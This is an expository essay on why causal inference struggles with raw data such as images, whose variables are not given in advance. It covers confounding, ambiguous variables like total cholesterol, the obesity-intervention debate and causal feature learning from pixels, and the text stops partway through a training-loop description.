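# Why causal models struggle with raw data whose variables are not specified in advance

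## What a causal model takes as given, and what raw data lacks

Causal inference is the branch of statistics and computer science that studies the effects of actions, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure, whether a tax makes people smoke less, or whether switching off a gene delays flowering. Its older mathematical tools assume that the variables are already given. A variable here is a quantity, such as dose, blood pressure or age, that somebody has named in advance, can measure for each case and could at least in principle change. Photographs, sound recordings and written text do not come divided into such variables. A digital photograph, for example, is a long row of numbers, and a doctor has no reason to ask how changing a single one would affect a patient. Researchers have spent years trying to connect causal tools to this kind of data, and since about 2021 many of them have called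 the work causal representation learning.

### Equations, arrows and interventions

Picture a room with two lamps. The brightness of lamp A drifts up and down by itself. A light sensor steers lamp B, so that B tends to be bright when A is. Write Z1 for the brightness of A and Z2 for that of B, on a scale where 0 is the average and 1 is the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The room then obeys

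Z2 = 0.8 Z1 + 0.6 N

where Z1 and N are independent standard normal variables, that is, bell-shaped random quantities with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. N stands for everything other than lamp A that moves lamp B, such as a jittery sensor. The weights keep the spread of Z2 at 1, because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and they give the two lamps a correlation of 0.8.

This is a small structural causal model, a set of equations that each give one variable as a function of its direct causes and noise. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, notes that algebra lets anyone rearrange an equation for a symptom in terms of a disease into one for the disease in terms of the symptom, even though the symptom does not cause the disease. The geneticist Sewall Wright dealt with this in the 1920s by drawing arrows next to his equations. Such a drawing is called a causal graph, and the one for the lamps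 has a single arrow, Z1 → Z2. Leaving out an arrow from Z2 back to Z1 amounts to claiming that nothing anyone does to lamp B will affect lamp A.

An intervention is an outside action that replaces the usual process for setting a variable. Pearl's notation do(Z2 = 2) means replacing the equation for Z2 with Z2 = 2 and leaving the rest of the model alone. Physically, someone disconnects the sensor and turns lamp B up to 2 by hand. This tells them nothing about lamp A, so P(Z1 | do(Z2 = 2)) is still the original bell curve around 0. Someone who merely notices that B is at 2 does learn about A, because P(Z1 | Z2 = 2), the distribution of Z1 over the moments when Z2 is 2, has mean 1.6 and standard deviation 0.6. For lamp A, seeing and doing lead to the same prediction about B, which averages 1.6 whether A drifts to 2 or someone sets it there.

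Observing the two brightnesses cannot show which lamp affects the other, however much data we collect. If lamp B varied on its own and affected lamp A, with Z1 = 0.8 Z2 + 0.6 N, the joint distribution of Z1 and Z2 would be exactly the same. It would also be the same if neither lamp affected the other and a hidden dimmer H drove both, with Z1 = √0.8 H + √0.2 N1 and Z2 = √0.8 H + √0.2 N2. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) explain in *From Statistical to Causal Learning* that, for any two variables, passive observation cannot distinguish between "X causes Y", "Y causes X" and "something else causes both" without background knowledge or further assumptions.

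The dimmer in the last of these rooms is a confounder, a common cause of the supposed cause and the outcome. A cruder version shows how much damage one can do. Let the mains voltage be high half the time, and let each lamp, independently of the other, be bright with probability 0.9 when the voltage is high and 0.1 when it is low. Among moments when A is bright, B is bright 82% of the time. Force A to be bright and B is bright 50% of the time, as it always was. In symbols, with a and b for "A is bright" and "B is bright" and h for the state of the voltage:

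- P(b | a) = Σ P(h | a) P(b | a, h)
- P(b | do(a)) = Σ P(h) P(b | a, h)

with both sums running over h. Only the weights differ. Seeing A bright makes high voltage more likely, and forcing it does not. The second formula lets an analyst compute the effect of an action from passive records, provided that the records include the voltage and that the analyst knows it to be a common cause. Statistics alone cannot supply that knowledge, as Pearl stresses. A quantity that lies on the causal path between treatment and outcome can show the same associations as a confounder, and adjusting for it can remove part of the effect under study.

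### The variable list comes first

Every step above relied on somebody first deciding that the room contains two brightnesses and perhaps a voltage. In Pearl's graphs, that decision fixes the nodes, and the modeller also decides which background factors to leave unexplained in the noise terms. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) observe in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* that a good deal of prior knowledge goes into choosing what to measure. They add that a full causal model should also specify which interventions are possible.

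The potential outcomes approach, which the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin developed and many epidemiologists prefer, doesn't need a graph, but it does need named variables. For each person i, it posits two numbers, the outcome with treatment, Y_i(1), and the outcome without it, Y_i(0), only one of which can be observed. Defining these numbers requires specifying a treatment and an outcome. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* explains that an intervention in this framework means setting a variable to a specific level, while in Pearl's graphs an analyst may intervene on any node. The treatment must also be precisely defined. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen warn that if "treated" covers three different doses, Y_i(1) no longer stands for a single number.

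Even causal discovery, which aims to learn the graph from data, takes the variables as given and learns only the arrows. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, list "a set of variables" as the first component of a causal graph model. In the simplest case, the unknown is an N by N table recording which variable directly causes which, and N is fixed before the search starts. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, reviews two decades of newer methods and also starts from "the random variables of interest", treating the case where the variables are not given as a related problem. For sciences that work with images and sequences, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, call this reliance on a fixed, often pre-defined set of variables "the crux of the difficulty". Ding, Huang and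 colleagues (2026), in *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover*, learn an unknown graph from images of a scene, but they too know beforehand what each node means.

Many discovery algorithms rest on two assumptions that matter a great deal for images. The causal Markov assumption is that each variable, once its direct causes are known, is independent of everything it does not affect. Faithfulness is the assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those that the Markov assumption implies for the graph. The PC algorithm, one of the oldest in the field, relies on both. It starts with a line between every pair of variables and deletes a line if knowing some set of other variables makes the pair independent. If lamp A drove lamp B and lamp B drove a third lamp, C, then A and C would be independent given B, and the algorithm would delete the line between them. It then tries to turn the remaining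 lines into arrows. It often cannot finish, because a chain running from C to A, or a B that drives both A and C, gives the same independences.

### Two lamps, 12,288 numbers

A camera in the room records colour images of 64 by 64 pixels. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so each image is a list X of 12,288 numbers. An unknown process g, involving lenses, walls and sensor electronics, turns the state of the lamps into the image, so X = g(Z1, Z2), apart from camera noise. Researchers call g the mixing function. An analyst who has the images but does not know about the lamps might apply the methods above to the 12,288 numbers as if they were variables.

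A question about this room might concern lamp A, but no single number in the image represents lamp A. The red value at one spot may follow the lamp's brightness quite well while the camera stands still, but if the tripod moves slightly, the same entry in the list records the wallpaper instead. Schölkopf and colleagues use the example of a finger that moves and makes a cube fall. This changes the positions of only two objects but a great many pixel values, and a change of camera angle or lighting may alter all of those values.

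Someone can intervene on a pixel by painting one spot of the image black in an editor, but both lamps will go on shining. The spot's value may have a correlation of nearly 0.8 with the brightness of lamp B, but it has no effect on lamp B. (The edit can affect a person or a program that looks at the picture, so pixels are a more sensible starting point for questions about viewers.) Averaging the pixels over lamp A's disc and drawing arrows from each pixel to the average doesn't help either. *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, a 2014 paper on what makes an image produce a given behaviour, rules this out because pixels constitute the features of an image, as atoms constitute a table. The paper reserves the word "cause" for things that can be manipulated separately, at least to some extent, and nobody can change the average without changing at least one pixel.

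In the correct graph, all the arrows run from the lamps to the pixels and none runs between pixels. Two spots on lamp A's disc brighten together because the same lamp lights both. For an analyst who has only pixels, the lamps are hidden confounders of every pair of lit pixels, and the PC algorithm assumes there are no hidden confounders. A related algorithm, Fast Causal Inference (FCI), allows for hidden common causes and can sometimes detect them. It could not detect them here, because with a slightly noisy camera no two lit pixels ever become fully independent, whatever other pixels the algorithm takes into account. If the lamps light the whole picture, FCI with perfect data would draw a line between every two of the 12,288 numbers, about 75 million lines in all, with an undetermined mark at both ends of each.

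Statisticians have ways to infer hidden quantities from measurements, and Ni gives a classic example. If four observed quantities each respond linearly to a single hidden quantity, plus independent noise, their covariances satisfy c12 c34 = c13 c24, which an analyst can check. Four pixels on lamp A would pass this check. But it depends on linearity, which fails when a lamp moves across the frame or the sensor saturates. And when there are several hidden quantities, covariances alone may not distinguish them from mixtures of them.

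Another problem is that neighbouring pixels are almost copies of each other. Suppose two pixels on lamp A always agree exactly, and a third pixel is on lamp B. Once either of the lamp A pixels is known, the other adds no information about lamp B, so the PC rule deletes both lines to the third pixel. The resulting graph shows no connection between lamp A's pixels and lamp B's, although their values move together. This violates faithfulness, because the independences come from the duplication and not from the causal structure. A camera with no noise would make the problem worse, because two well-chosen pixels would determine the state of both lamps and therefore every other pixel value in the image.

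Real cameras have noise, so the copies are imperfect, but this helps more in theory than in practice. Suppose each pixel equals the brightness of its lamp plus independent noise with standard deviation 0.1. A pixel on A and a pixel on B then have a correlation of 0.79. Controlling for one neighbouring pixel on A reduces the correlation to 0.09, and controlling for 99 reduces it to about 0.0013. A standard test at the 5% level would need about two million images to have a 50% chance of distinguishing that last correlation from zero. According to Ni's review, guarantees for finite samples often require the relevant associations to stay a certain distance from zero, and near-copies push them towards it. The number of pixels is a smaller problem than it looks. According to Glymour and colleagues, PC can handle tens of thousands of variables when the true graph is sparse and the relations are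 simple, although pixels under shared lamps do not form a sparse graph.

Text has the same problem. "The left lamp is dimmer than the right one" and "the right lamp is dimmer than the left one" use the same words but have opposite meanings, while "the right-hand light is the stronger" means the same as the first in mostly different words. So neither the word in a given position nor the presence of "left" is the variable. Changing a word in the report also doesn't dim either lamp, though it may well change what a reader does. In audio, one second of speech at a common recording rate is 16,000 numbers, each giving the air pressure at one instant. Delaying the recording by a thousandth of a second moves every value 16 places along the list without changing what the speaker said or how. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen contrast this with chess, where a programmer can start from pieces and board positions,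 whereas it is not clear what the basic symbols of spoken language are.

### Why prediction gets by without names

Machine learning nevertheless works very well on these kinds of data. Schölkopf and colleagues classify datasets by whether they come from passive observation or from interventions, and by whether they are raw or hand-engineered, meaning that people have already arranged them into meaningful variables. They note that statistical models can learn efficiently from both raw and hand-engineered observational data. Causal models, however, often need data from several environments or from interventions, and raw data does not directly reveal anything about causes.

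A program that estimates the probability that a photograph shows a dog needs P(Y | X = x), where x is the whole image, and never has to divide the image into meaningful parts. Shuffling the image's 12,288 numbers into another fixed order, or replacing them with any reversible code, would leave the best possible prediction exactly as good. The prediction holds only while conditions stay the same. In another example from Schölkopf and colleagues, stork numbers predict birth rates across Europe reasonably well, but a change in the stork population would not change the number of births.

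A causal query has the form P(Y | do(...)), and the analyst must specify what to intervene on. If that is the whole image, the query is well defined, and an experimenter could run a trial that shows different images to different people. But the trial would only measure the effects of those particular images. It would not isolate the effect of dimming a lamp in the scene, because two images rarely differ in the lamp alone.

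### Choosing, recovering and using variables

People use "the problem of causality in raw data" loosely to refer to three different problems, and solving one may do little to solve the others.

Choosing the variables means deciding which quantities the model should describe. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (2022) reports one school of thought that defines causal variables as the aspects of a system on which someone can intervene. The brightnesses of the two lamps seem to qualify, since each lamp has a knob, but the definition leaves much of the choice open. The sum and difference of the brightnesses predict anything that the brightnesses themselves predict, but "raise the sum by one" does not specify which knob to turn, and the choice matters because turning up A also brightens B, while turning up B leaves A unchanged. Schölkopf and colleagues also hold that the right level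 of detail depends on the task and on which interventions the data contain, so the same video might call for different variables in different studies.

Even if everyone agrees that the two brightnesses are what matters, the analyst must still recover them from images without knowing g. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) sets the standard that changing one learned quantity should correspond to changing one real causal factor, with the effects spreading as they would in the real system. Predicting well or reconstructing the image faithfully is not enough to meet this standard. *Causal Representation Meets Stochastic Modeling under Generic Geometry* (2026) also points out that the hidden variables are often not identifiable, which means that even unlimited data would fit several incompatible answers.

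Even when a program recovers the variables fairly well, using them to estimate an effect introduces further error. Suppose a program reads lamp A's brightness from each image with an independent error of standard deviation 0.5, and an analyst then regresses the true brightness of lamp B on these readings. The slope is 0.8 / 1.25 = 0.64, a fifth below the true effect of 0.8. Collecting more images would not remove this bias.

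## When variables are badly chosen: the debate from 2004

Philosophers and epidemiologists faced the problem of variable choice well before anyone tried to draw causal graphs over images. Their examples came from blood tests and body weight. Each variable had a name, a unit and an established measurement method, but causal questions about it could still have no single answer.

### Two kinds of cholesterol

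In 2004 the philosophers Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, worked through an invented example about heart disease. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol causes the disease and high-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol prevents it, but researchers who don't know this measure only the total. HDL is high in 20% of people and LDL in 40%, independently of each other, which gives four groups:

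| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Chance of heart disease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 8% | 0.3 |

Among people with medium total cholesterol, the rate of heart disease is

P(disease | medium) = (0.12 × 0.1 + 0.32 × 0.8) / 0.44 ≈ 0.61

This figure is accurate, and an insurer who knew only a patient's total cholesterol could not make a better prediction. But a doctor cannot use it to predict what would happen if she set a patient's total to medium. If she does so with high HDL and low LDL, the chance of disease is 10%. With low HDL and high LDL, it is 80%. The rate in the whole population is 48%, so setting everyone's total to medium could prevent most cases or add many. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous, because the value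 of the manipulated variable does not determine the values of the underlying variables that affect the outcome.

HDL and LDL are components of total cholesterol rather than causes of it, so "the effect of medium total cholesterol" has no correct value. This problem differs from confounding, as in the example where the mains voltage drives the lamps, because under confounding the effect of an action still has a definite value.

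Randomization, the usual cure for confounding, doesn't help either. Suppose researchers recruit people with low total cholesterol, whose risk of heart disease is 40%, and give a random half of them a drug that brings the total up to medium. If the drug works by raising HDL, their risk falls to 10%. A second team, whose drug raises LDL, sees the risk rise to 80%. A drug that raises LDL in a share w of patients and HDL in the rest produces a rate of 0.1 + 0.7w, which can be anywhere between the two. Both trials are sound, and each team's result is correct for its own drug. But neither team can tell from its own data that the result depends on how the drug changed the total, and only someone who compares the trials has reason to suspect it. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, recount that early experiments with cholesterol-changing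 diets contradicted each other in this way.

Spirtes and Scheines say an honest analyst could instead give the whole range, put probabilities on the different ways of reaching medium, or answer "can't tell". They regard a single number without a warning as misleading, and a randomized trial produces such a number.

Total cholesterol can also mislead causal discovery algorithms. In the full example, high HDL raises the chance of a "Disease 1" from 20% to 90%, and high LDL raises the chance of a "Disease 2" from 30% to 80%. The two diseases are independent in the whole population. Among people with medium total cholesterol, however, those with Disease 1 are more likely to have high HDL and therefore low LDL, so 49% of them have Disease 2, compared with 78% of those without Disease 1. When two independent variables become dependent once a third is known, algorithms like PC treat this as a sign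 that the first two cause the third. Casini, Moneta and Capasso, in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, point out that such an algorithm would draw arrows from both diseases into total cholesterol. An analyst would then conclude that changing total cholesterol has no effect on Disease 1, even though a drug that raises HDL would increase the chance of the disease from 20% to 90%. When Spirtes and Scheines allow for ambiguous manipulations, they change the entry for this effect from "none" to "can't tell".

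Casini and colleagues also found a way to detect some of these variables. They break the data down into independent sources of variation, which statistical methods can do if the sources don't follow a bell curve. Total cholesterol has no variation of its own, because everything that disturbs it also disturbs one of the two diseases. If the diseases caused it, it would normally have some. The test needs measurements of effects of both HDL and LDL. If the data include only one of the diseases, the analyst can suspect total cholesterol but can't be sure.

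A second example from Spirtes and Scheines changes only the last column of the table. The chance of heart disease is now 0.1 when total cholesterol is low, 0.3 when it is medium and 0.8 when it is high, whichever kind of cholesterol is responsible. Setting the total to medium produces a rate of 0.3 however the doctor does it, so total cholesterol is a good causal variable for heart disease. It is still a bad one for Disease 1, because a medium total can mean a chance of either 0.9 or 0.2. Whether total cholesterol is a good causal variable therefore depends on the outcome. It is good when all the states that share a value also share an effect on that outcome, which is the idea behind later attempts to build variables out of pixels.

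The well-behaved case violates the faithfulness assumption. In the second example, heart disease is independent of HDL and LDL given total cholesterol, but only because two of the probabilities are exactly equal. Faithfulness excludes such coincidences. Taken literally, it would mean that total cholesterol never has a determinate effect on heart disease, so Spirtes and Scheines had to relax it.

Rubenstein and colleagues turned the cholesterol problem into a general test for whether a coarse causal model fits a detailed one. The consequences of any intervention in the detailed model, summarized in the coarse variables, must match what the coarse model predicts for the corresponding coarse intervention. Total cholesterol fails in the first example because two detailed interventions, with results of 0.1 and 0.8, both correspond to "set the total to medium", for which the coarse model makes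 only one prediction. In a linear model where many small causes act on many small effects, the average cause passes the test as a variable for the average effect if every small cause has the same total influence. LDL and HDL don't meet this condition because they push in opposite directions. The result also depends on which interventions the modeller allows, and with a larger set the same average could fail.

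### One system in two descriptions

Adding LDL and HDL together loses information. Spirtes shows in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* that causal reasoning can run into difficulty even when the new variables contain exactly the same information as the old ones.

Consider many pairs of particles on a line. Their positions, P1 and P2, are independent standard normal variables, and each particle stays where it is unless something moves it. Neither affects the other, so the causal graph has no arrow between them. Now describe each pair by two other numbers:

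- C = 2P1 + P2
- D = P1 + 2P2

We can recover the positions from C and D, since P1 = (2C − D)/3 and P2 = (2D − C)/3. C and D each have variance 5 and their covariance is 4, so their correlation is 0.8, the same as for the two lamps. Yet each also keeps its value until something changes it, and there is still no arrow to draw between them. There is no hidden common cause either, because P1 and P2 describe the same facts as C and D and so don't cause them.

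Spirtes adds a fourth possible explanation for the lamps' correlation, that the two variables are mixtures of unrelated quantities. C and D violate the usual form of the causal Markov assumption because they are correlated without any causal connection.

An intervention on one variable in either pair, the particle positions or C and D, can become a joint intervention on both variables in the other. If P1 = 2 and P2 = 3, then C = 7 and D = 8. Moving the first particle to 0 and leaving the second alone changes C to 3 and D to 6. Conversely, setting C to 0 while leaving D at 8 requires moving the particles to −8/3 and 16/3.

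In this example both graphs lack arrows. The graph itself changes if the original variables affect each other. Spirtes takes a system in which A causes B, with B = 3A + e_B and A = e_A, and mixes the variables as before, so that C = 2A + B and D = A + 2B. Once the system has settled down, the new variables obey

- C = D − e_C
- D = (4/3) C + (1/3) e_D

where e_C and e_D are the same mixtures of the original noise terms. A single arrow has become a loop in which C depends on D and D depends on C, and the noise terms are now correlated. When Spirtes wrote, nobody had an algorithm with a proof of reliability for graphs that contain both loops and correlated noise. An analyst who had happened to start from C and D would have had no dependable way to study a system that is trivial in terms of A and B.

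Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends the result to linear structural equation models in general. A linear model can be written as x = Mx + e, where the matrix M contains the strengths of the arrows. For any invertible mixing T, the variables y = Tx satisfy y = (TMT⁻¹)y + Te, which is another linear model, usually with different arrows and correlated noise. The title refers to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. "Grue" sounds contrived to an English speaker, but someone who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

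### What simplicity and experiments can settle

Preferring the simpler description settles some cases but not others. It works for A and B, where one description has a single arrow and independent noise and the other has a loop and correlated noise. It fails for the particles, because (P1 + P2)/√2 and (P1 − P2)/√2 are also independent standard normal variables with no arrow between them, which makes this description as simple as the one in terms of positions. An analyst of a linear system with bell-shaped noise learns little by finding a set of variables that satisfies the Markov assumption, because, according to Spirtes, every such system has infinitely many of these sets.

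Experiments seem more promising, because people can push a particle more easily than a weighted sum. Spirtes grants this for the particles, which are in different places. Changing C while D stays the same would mean moving both particles at the same instant by coordinated amounts, and no mechanism could do that reliably without a signal faster than light. But he doubts that the argument applies to most sciences. Inflation and gross domestic product don't occupy separate regions of space, and neither do intelligence and personality. A drug could well change total cholesterol without changing the difference between LDL and HDL, and then the sum and difference would describe its action better than LDL and HDL do.

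It can also be hard to say which actions are interventions on which variables. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates this with a dialogue, adapted here to the room with the lamps. Sofia believes that lamp A drives lamp B, and predicts that setting B to 2 will leave A as it was. Omar does something that brings B to 2, and A changes as well. Sofia replies that he must have touched A too, so he did not perform the intervention she meant. But if an action counts as an intervention on B only when it leaves the distribution of A unchanged, her prediction cannot fail, even in a room where B drives A.

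Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under this natural reading, every causal model that fits the passive data is also valid for interventions, so no experiment could refute it. They also prove that no way of matching actions to interventions can both avoid this circularity and satisfy four intuitive requirements. They then examine five ways that do avoid it but may violate some of the requirements. Experiments can therefore help to select variables, but someone has to decide which physical actions count as interventions on which variables, without considering whether the results fit the model. For lamp B, the intervention could be defined as unplugging the sensor and turning a particular knob.

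Opinions differ on how subjective the choice of variables is. Rubenstein and colleagues write that there is no "correct" model, only models that are or aren't consistent with each other, and a forum post, *Your causal variables are irreducibly subjective*, goes further. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, assumes instead that some choices are better than others for causal analysis, and defends several criteria. Setting a variable should have an unambiguous effect on the others, and total cholesterol fails this test. It should also be possible to set each variable independently of the rest, so LDL, HDL and their sum do not belong in one model as three separate causes. Woodward also favours quantities that people can measure and manipulate, such as the pressure of a gas, and variables whose causal relations are few and hold across a wide range of circumstances.

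These criteria depend on the investigator's aim. Woodward denies that this makes them arbitrary, because once the aim is causal explanation, the system under study determines which variables serve it. The criteria can still conflict. A laboratory may find total cholesterol easier to measure than its two components, but the total is useless for planning treatment in the first example.

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, is less optimistic about the theory behind such criteria. She criticizes Woodward's 2003 account of causal explanation, which some philosophers had used to argue that biology or economics can sometimes explain an event better than physics can. She argues that the account, as it stands, places no effective constraints on variables, so it either gives no reason to prefer the higher-level explanation or systematically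 favors explanations that are too high-level. The 2015 criteria are at least the kind of constraint she found missing, though most of them are matters of degree and an investigator still has to weigh them against each other.

### Does obesity shorten life?

Epidemiologists were meanwhile arguing about a practical version of the problem. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (Dong, 2022) traces a dispute that Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman started in 2008 with a paper on whether obesity shortens life. They imagined two trials in which obese people lose weight, one through exercise and the other through diet, and expected fewer deaths in the exercise trial. If they are right, "the effect of obesity on mortality" has no single value. They advised researchers who want to inform policy to study diet and exercise instead.

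This advice follows from the requirement that different ways of setting a variable to a given value should lead to much the same distribution of outcomes. The potential outcomes approach depends on this requirement, as the example of the three doses showed. The statistician Paul Holland was stricter and accepted as causes only things that could in principle be treatments in an experiment. Dong finds this too strict because it rules out mass, chemical composition and every other attribute that scientists routinely treat as a cause.

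Pearl replied to Hernán and Taubman in 2018. As Dong presents the argument, the effect of obesity is the effect of do(obesity = x), an ideal operation that changes nothing else in the model. Exercise and dieting are imperfect ways of carrying out this operation, and their side effects are not part of the effect of obesity. The definition also doesn't have to name an action that somebody could perform. Dong supports this with an example from Woodward: nobody can double the distance between the earth and the moon, but Newtonian mechanics determines how that would affect the tides.

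Pearl's reply is convincing where a theory determines what the ideal operation would be, as mechanics does for the moon. It does not help with total cholesterol, because writing do(total = medium) in a model that contains only the total does not determine whether the answer is 0.1 or 0.8.

Dong's own analysis accounts for both cases. Dong counts an intervention as well-defined for a given study if it meets two conditions. The effect must be sufficiently determinate under every ideal intervention that researchers can conceive of, and the intervention they actually have must allow them to estimate that effect. Total cholesterol fails the first condition. Obesity may fail only the second, because exercise also affects the outcome by a route that bypasses obesity. Dong calls this kind of intervention "ham-handed", though others say "fat-handed".

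Suppose that losing a certain amount of weight prevents 3 deaths per 1,000 people, and that exercise prevents another 4 by strengthening the heart. The diet trial then shows a benefit of 3 and the exercise trial a benefit of 7. If another study has measured the effect of exercise on people whose weight stays the same, researchers can subtract the 4, and the two trials agree. Total cholesterol can't be corrected this way. Changing the total while holding HDL fixed means changing LDL, so the analyst has replaced total cholesterol with LDL. Dong argues that analysts should replace the variable when the ambiguity is serious. When it is mild, a coarse variable may still be worth keeping because it is easier to measure or covers more cases.

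Physiologists would have to determine whether obesity meets the first condition. If excess fat leads to disease by very different routes in different people, then even a perfect intervention on obesity would have no determinate effect, and Hernán and Taubman would be right, though for a reason they did not give. If the routes are similar, obesity remains a useful variable for questions that are hard to answer using diet and exercise, such as forecasting a country's death rate over several decades.

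Dong agrees with Pearl on most of this but thinks Pearl is too relaxed about using race as a causal variable. Depending on the account of race, an imagined intervention on it could change some of a person's genes, change her upbringing too, or change her ancestors. These interventions could have very different effects on wages, for example, and more data would not resolve the disagreement because it is about what race is. Dong recommends avoiding race as a causal variable by default, and expecting anyone who does use it to say first which of these things they mean.

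### A feature that predicts perfectly

A learned image feature, a number that a trained program computes from the pixels, is less suited to a causal model than any of these variables. Total cholesterol at least had components that a chemist could look for. The program uses the feature because it predicts something in the training images, and a feature can do that regardless of how it came to have its value.

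Suppose that lamp A stays at one setting throughout the training footage while lamp B varies, and that a program learns to predict the reading of a meter that responds only to B. Because A never changes, the program can predict the reading perfectly from a single feature, the total brightness Z1 + Z2. But the effect of raising that total by one unit depends on how it is raised. Turning up B by hand raises the reading by 1. Turning up A with the sensor unplugged does not change the reading. With the sensor plugged in, turning up A by 0.56 raises B by 0.44, so the reading rises by 0.44. More footage of the same kind would not help to choose among these answers, since the total already predicts the reading perfectly.

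Fitting a causal graph to the learned features would not show that they are well chosen either. Jørgensen and colleagues show that for any set of features computed from pixels, and any list of actions, some causal model reproduces how the features behave under every action on the list. The modeller only has to draw an arrow between every pair of features and then, after seeing the results, decide which intervention each action was. Such a model fits the total brightness of the lamps as easily as it fits the brightness of lamp B.

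## Building variables from pixels by their effects: work from 2014

In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Krzysztof Chalupka, Pietro Perona and Frederick Eberhardt proposed building features from pixels based on what the features cause rather than what they predict. Two images count as the same if showing either one to a viewer has the same effect on the viewer's behaviour. The viewer can be a person, an animal, a neuron or a program. The causal variable is whatever distinguishes images with different effects. It is a macro-variable, a coarse variable made by grouping many detailed states. The method became known as causal feature learning.

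### Grouping images by prediction and by effect

The main example uses small black-and-white images that contain a vertical bar, a horizontal bar, both or neither. The vertical bar appears when a hidden fair coin, H1, lands heads, and the horizontal bar appears when a second hidden fair coin, H2, does. The behaviour T could be whether a certain neuron fires unusually fast within half a second of the image appearing. A horizontal bar in the image makes this more likely. H1 also makes this more likely, but not through the image. If H1 stood for a nearby tree, the neuron might respond to the tree's smell.

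*Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation* (Chalupka, 2017) gives firing probabilities for this example. The neuron always fires if the image has a horizontal bar and H1 is heads, and never fires if neither is true. It fires two times in three if only the bar is present, and one time in three if only H1 is heads.

| Bars in the image | Chance of firing when the image turns up by itself | Chance of firing when an experimenter shows it |
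| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0.17 |
| Vertical only | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Horizontal only | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Both | 1 | 0.83 |

When an image with only a vertical bar appears without intervention, H1 must be heads, so the chance of firing is 1/3. When an experimenter shows the same image, H1 is unaffected and is still heads only half the time, so the chance is 1/6. This is the same difference between seeing and forcing as with the mains voltage and the lamps. P(T | I = i) denotes the first chance and P(T | man(I = i)) the second, where man(I = i) means replacing the whole image with image i without intervening on anything else.

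The observational partition puts two images in the same group if they have the same P(T | I = i), and in this example it has four groups. The causal partition groups them by P(T | man(I = i)) and has two. The visual cause of the firing, C, is the variable that indicates which causal group an image belongs to, which here depends on whether there is a horizontal bar. Chalupka and his colleagues call whatever distinguishes the observational groups within a causal group the spurious correlate, S, which here is the vertical bar. A classifier trained to predict the firing would use both bars, because both help predict it.

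They prove that C and S together contain everything the image can reveal about T, and that no variable with lower entropy, a measure of the information needed to specify a value, does the same. However, the separation is not always complete. Suppose the only possible images are all black and all white, and some hidden cause affects both the image and the behaviour. The two partitions then coincide and S has nothing to distinguish, but seeing a white image and showing one can still lead to different predictions.

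### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

Measuring the effect of every image separately is infeasible, since there are about 10^30 possible black-and-white images of just 10 by 10 pixels. The observational partition is much easier to get, because an ordinary classifier can learn it from data collected without intervening.

In the table, every observational group lies inside one causal group, so the causal partition is a coarsening of the observational one. When this is true, an experimenter needs to test only one image from each observational group, four here, showing each often enough to estimate a probability. She can then give the other images in each group the same causal label as the tested one and train a neural network to predict the labels of new images from their pixels.

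The Causal Coarsening Theorem is meant to show that the causal partition is normally a coarsening of the observational partition. It assumes that the behaviour comes after the image and is not depicted in it, that all the variables are discrete, and that the hidden causes in the model include every common cause of image and behaviour. The 2014 version states that the coarsening holds for all probability distributions that produce a given observational partition, except for a set of measure zero, which means that a distribution drawn at random would have zero probability of being in that set.

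The theorem is false in this form. It fails if the example is changed so that the neuron fires with the same probability q when there is only a horizontal bar and when there is only H1. Any image with a single bar then predicts firing with probability q, so all single-bar images belong to one observational group. But showing a horizontal bar produces firing with probability (1 + q)/2, and showing a vertical bar does so with probability q/2. These differ for every q, so an experimenter who tested one image from the group would mislabel the images with the other bar. Such failures are typical when two images share a prediction, because that requirement puts only one equation on the distribution, and most distributions that satisfy it still give the two images different effects.

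Chalupka's 2017 version instead fixes the causal partition and the confounding partition, which groups two images together if each state of the hidden causes makes them equally probable. Among all distributions with a given pair of these partitions, the causal partition is a coarsening of the observational one except in a set of measure zero. Images with different effects therefore also differ in what they predict, unless the probabilities happen to balance exactly.

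To save experiments with this theorem, an analyst has to assume that no such balance has occurred, and that images share a prediction because they share an effect and a relation to the hidden causes. Chalupka defends the assumption by arguing that if nature contains macro-variables, shared effects are not a coincidence, whereas an exact balance among several unrelated probabilities would be. The assumption resembles faithfulness, which also excludes coincidences. Without some real grouping of this kind, the theorem would still be true but would save no experiments, because in almost all distributions no two images have exactly the same predictive probability, so every observational group would contain only one image.

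Near-coincidences are a bigger practical worry than exact ones. If a vertical bar predicted firing with probability 0.49 and a horizontal bar with probability 0.51, the theorem would apply, but a standard test at the 5% level would need about 4,800 images of each kind to have a 50% chance of detecting the difference. A program with less data could easily merge the two groups and assign one the wrong effect.

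### Editing an image to change its effect

Once a program has learned C, it can also try to change it. The manipulator function takes an image and a target causal group, and returns the most similar image that belongs to that group. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* trains it in a loop:

1. Train a neural network to predict each image's effect from its pixels, starting with the labels from the experiments above.
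2. Pick some images at random, and for each one a target effect that it doesn't have now.
3. For each starting image i, search for an image j that minimizes (1 − α)|C(j) − c| + α d(i, j). Here C(j) is the effect that the network predicts, c is the target, d is the distance between the two images and α sets how much that distance matters.
4. Show the new images to the viewer and record what actually happens.
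5. Add the images and the true responses to the training data, and start again.

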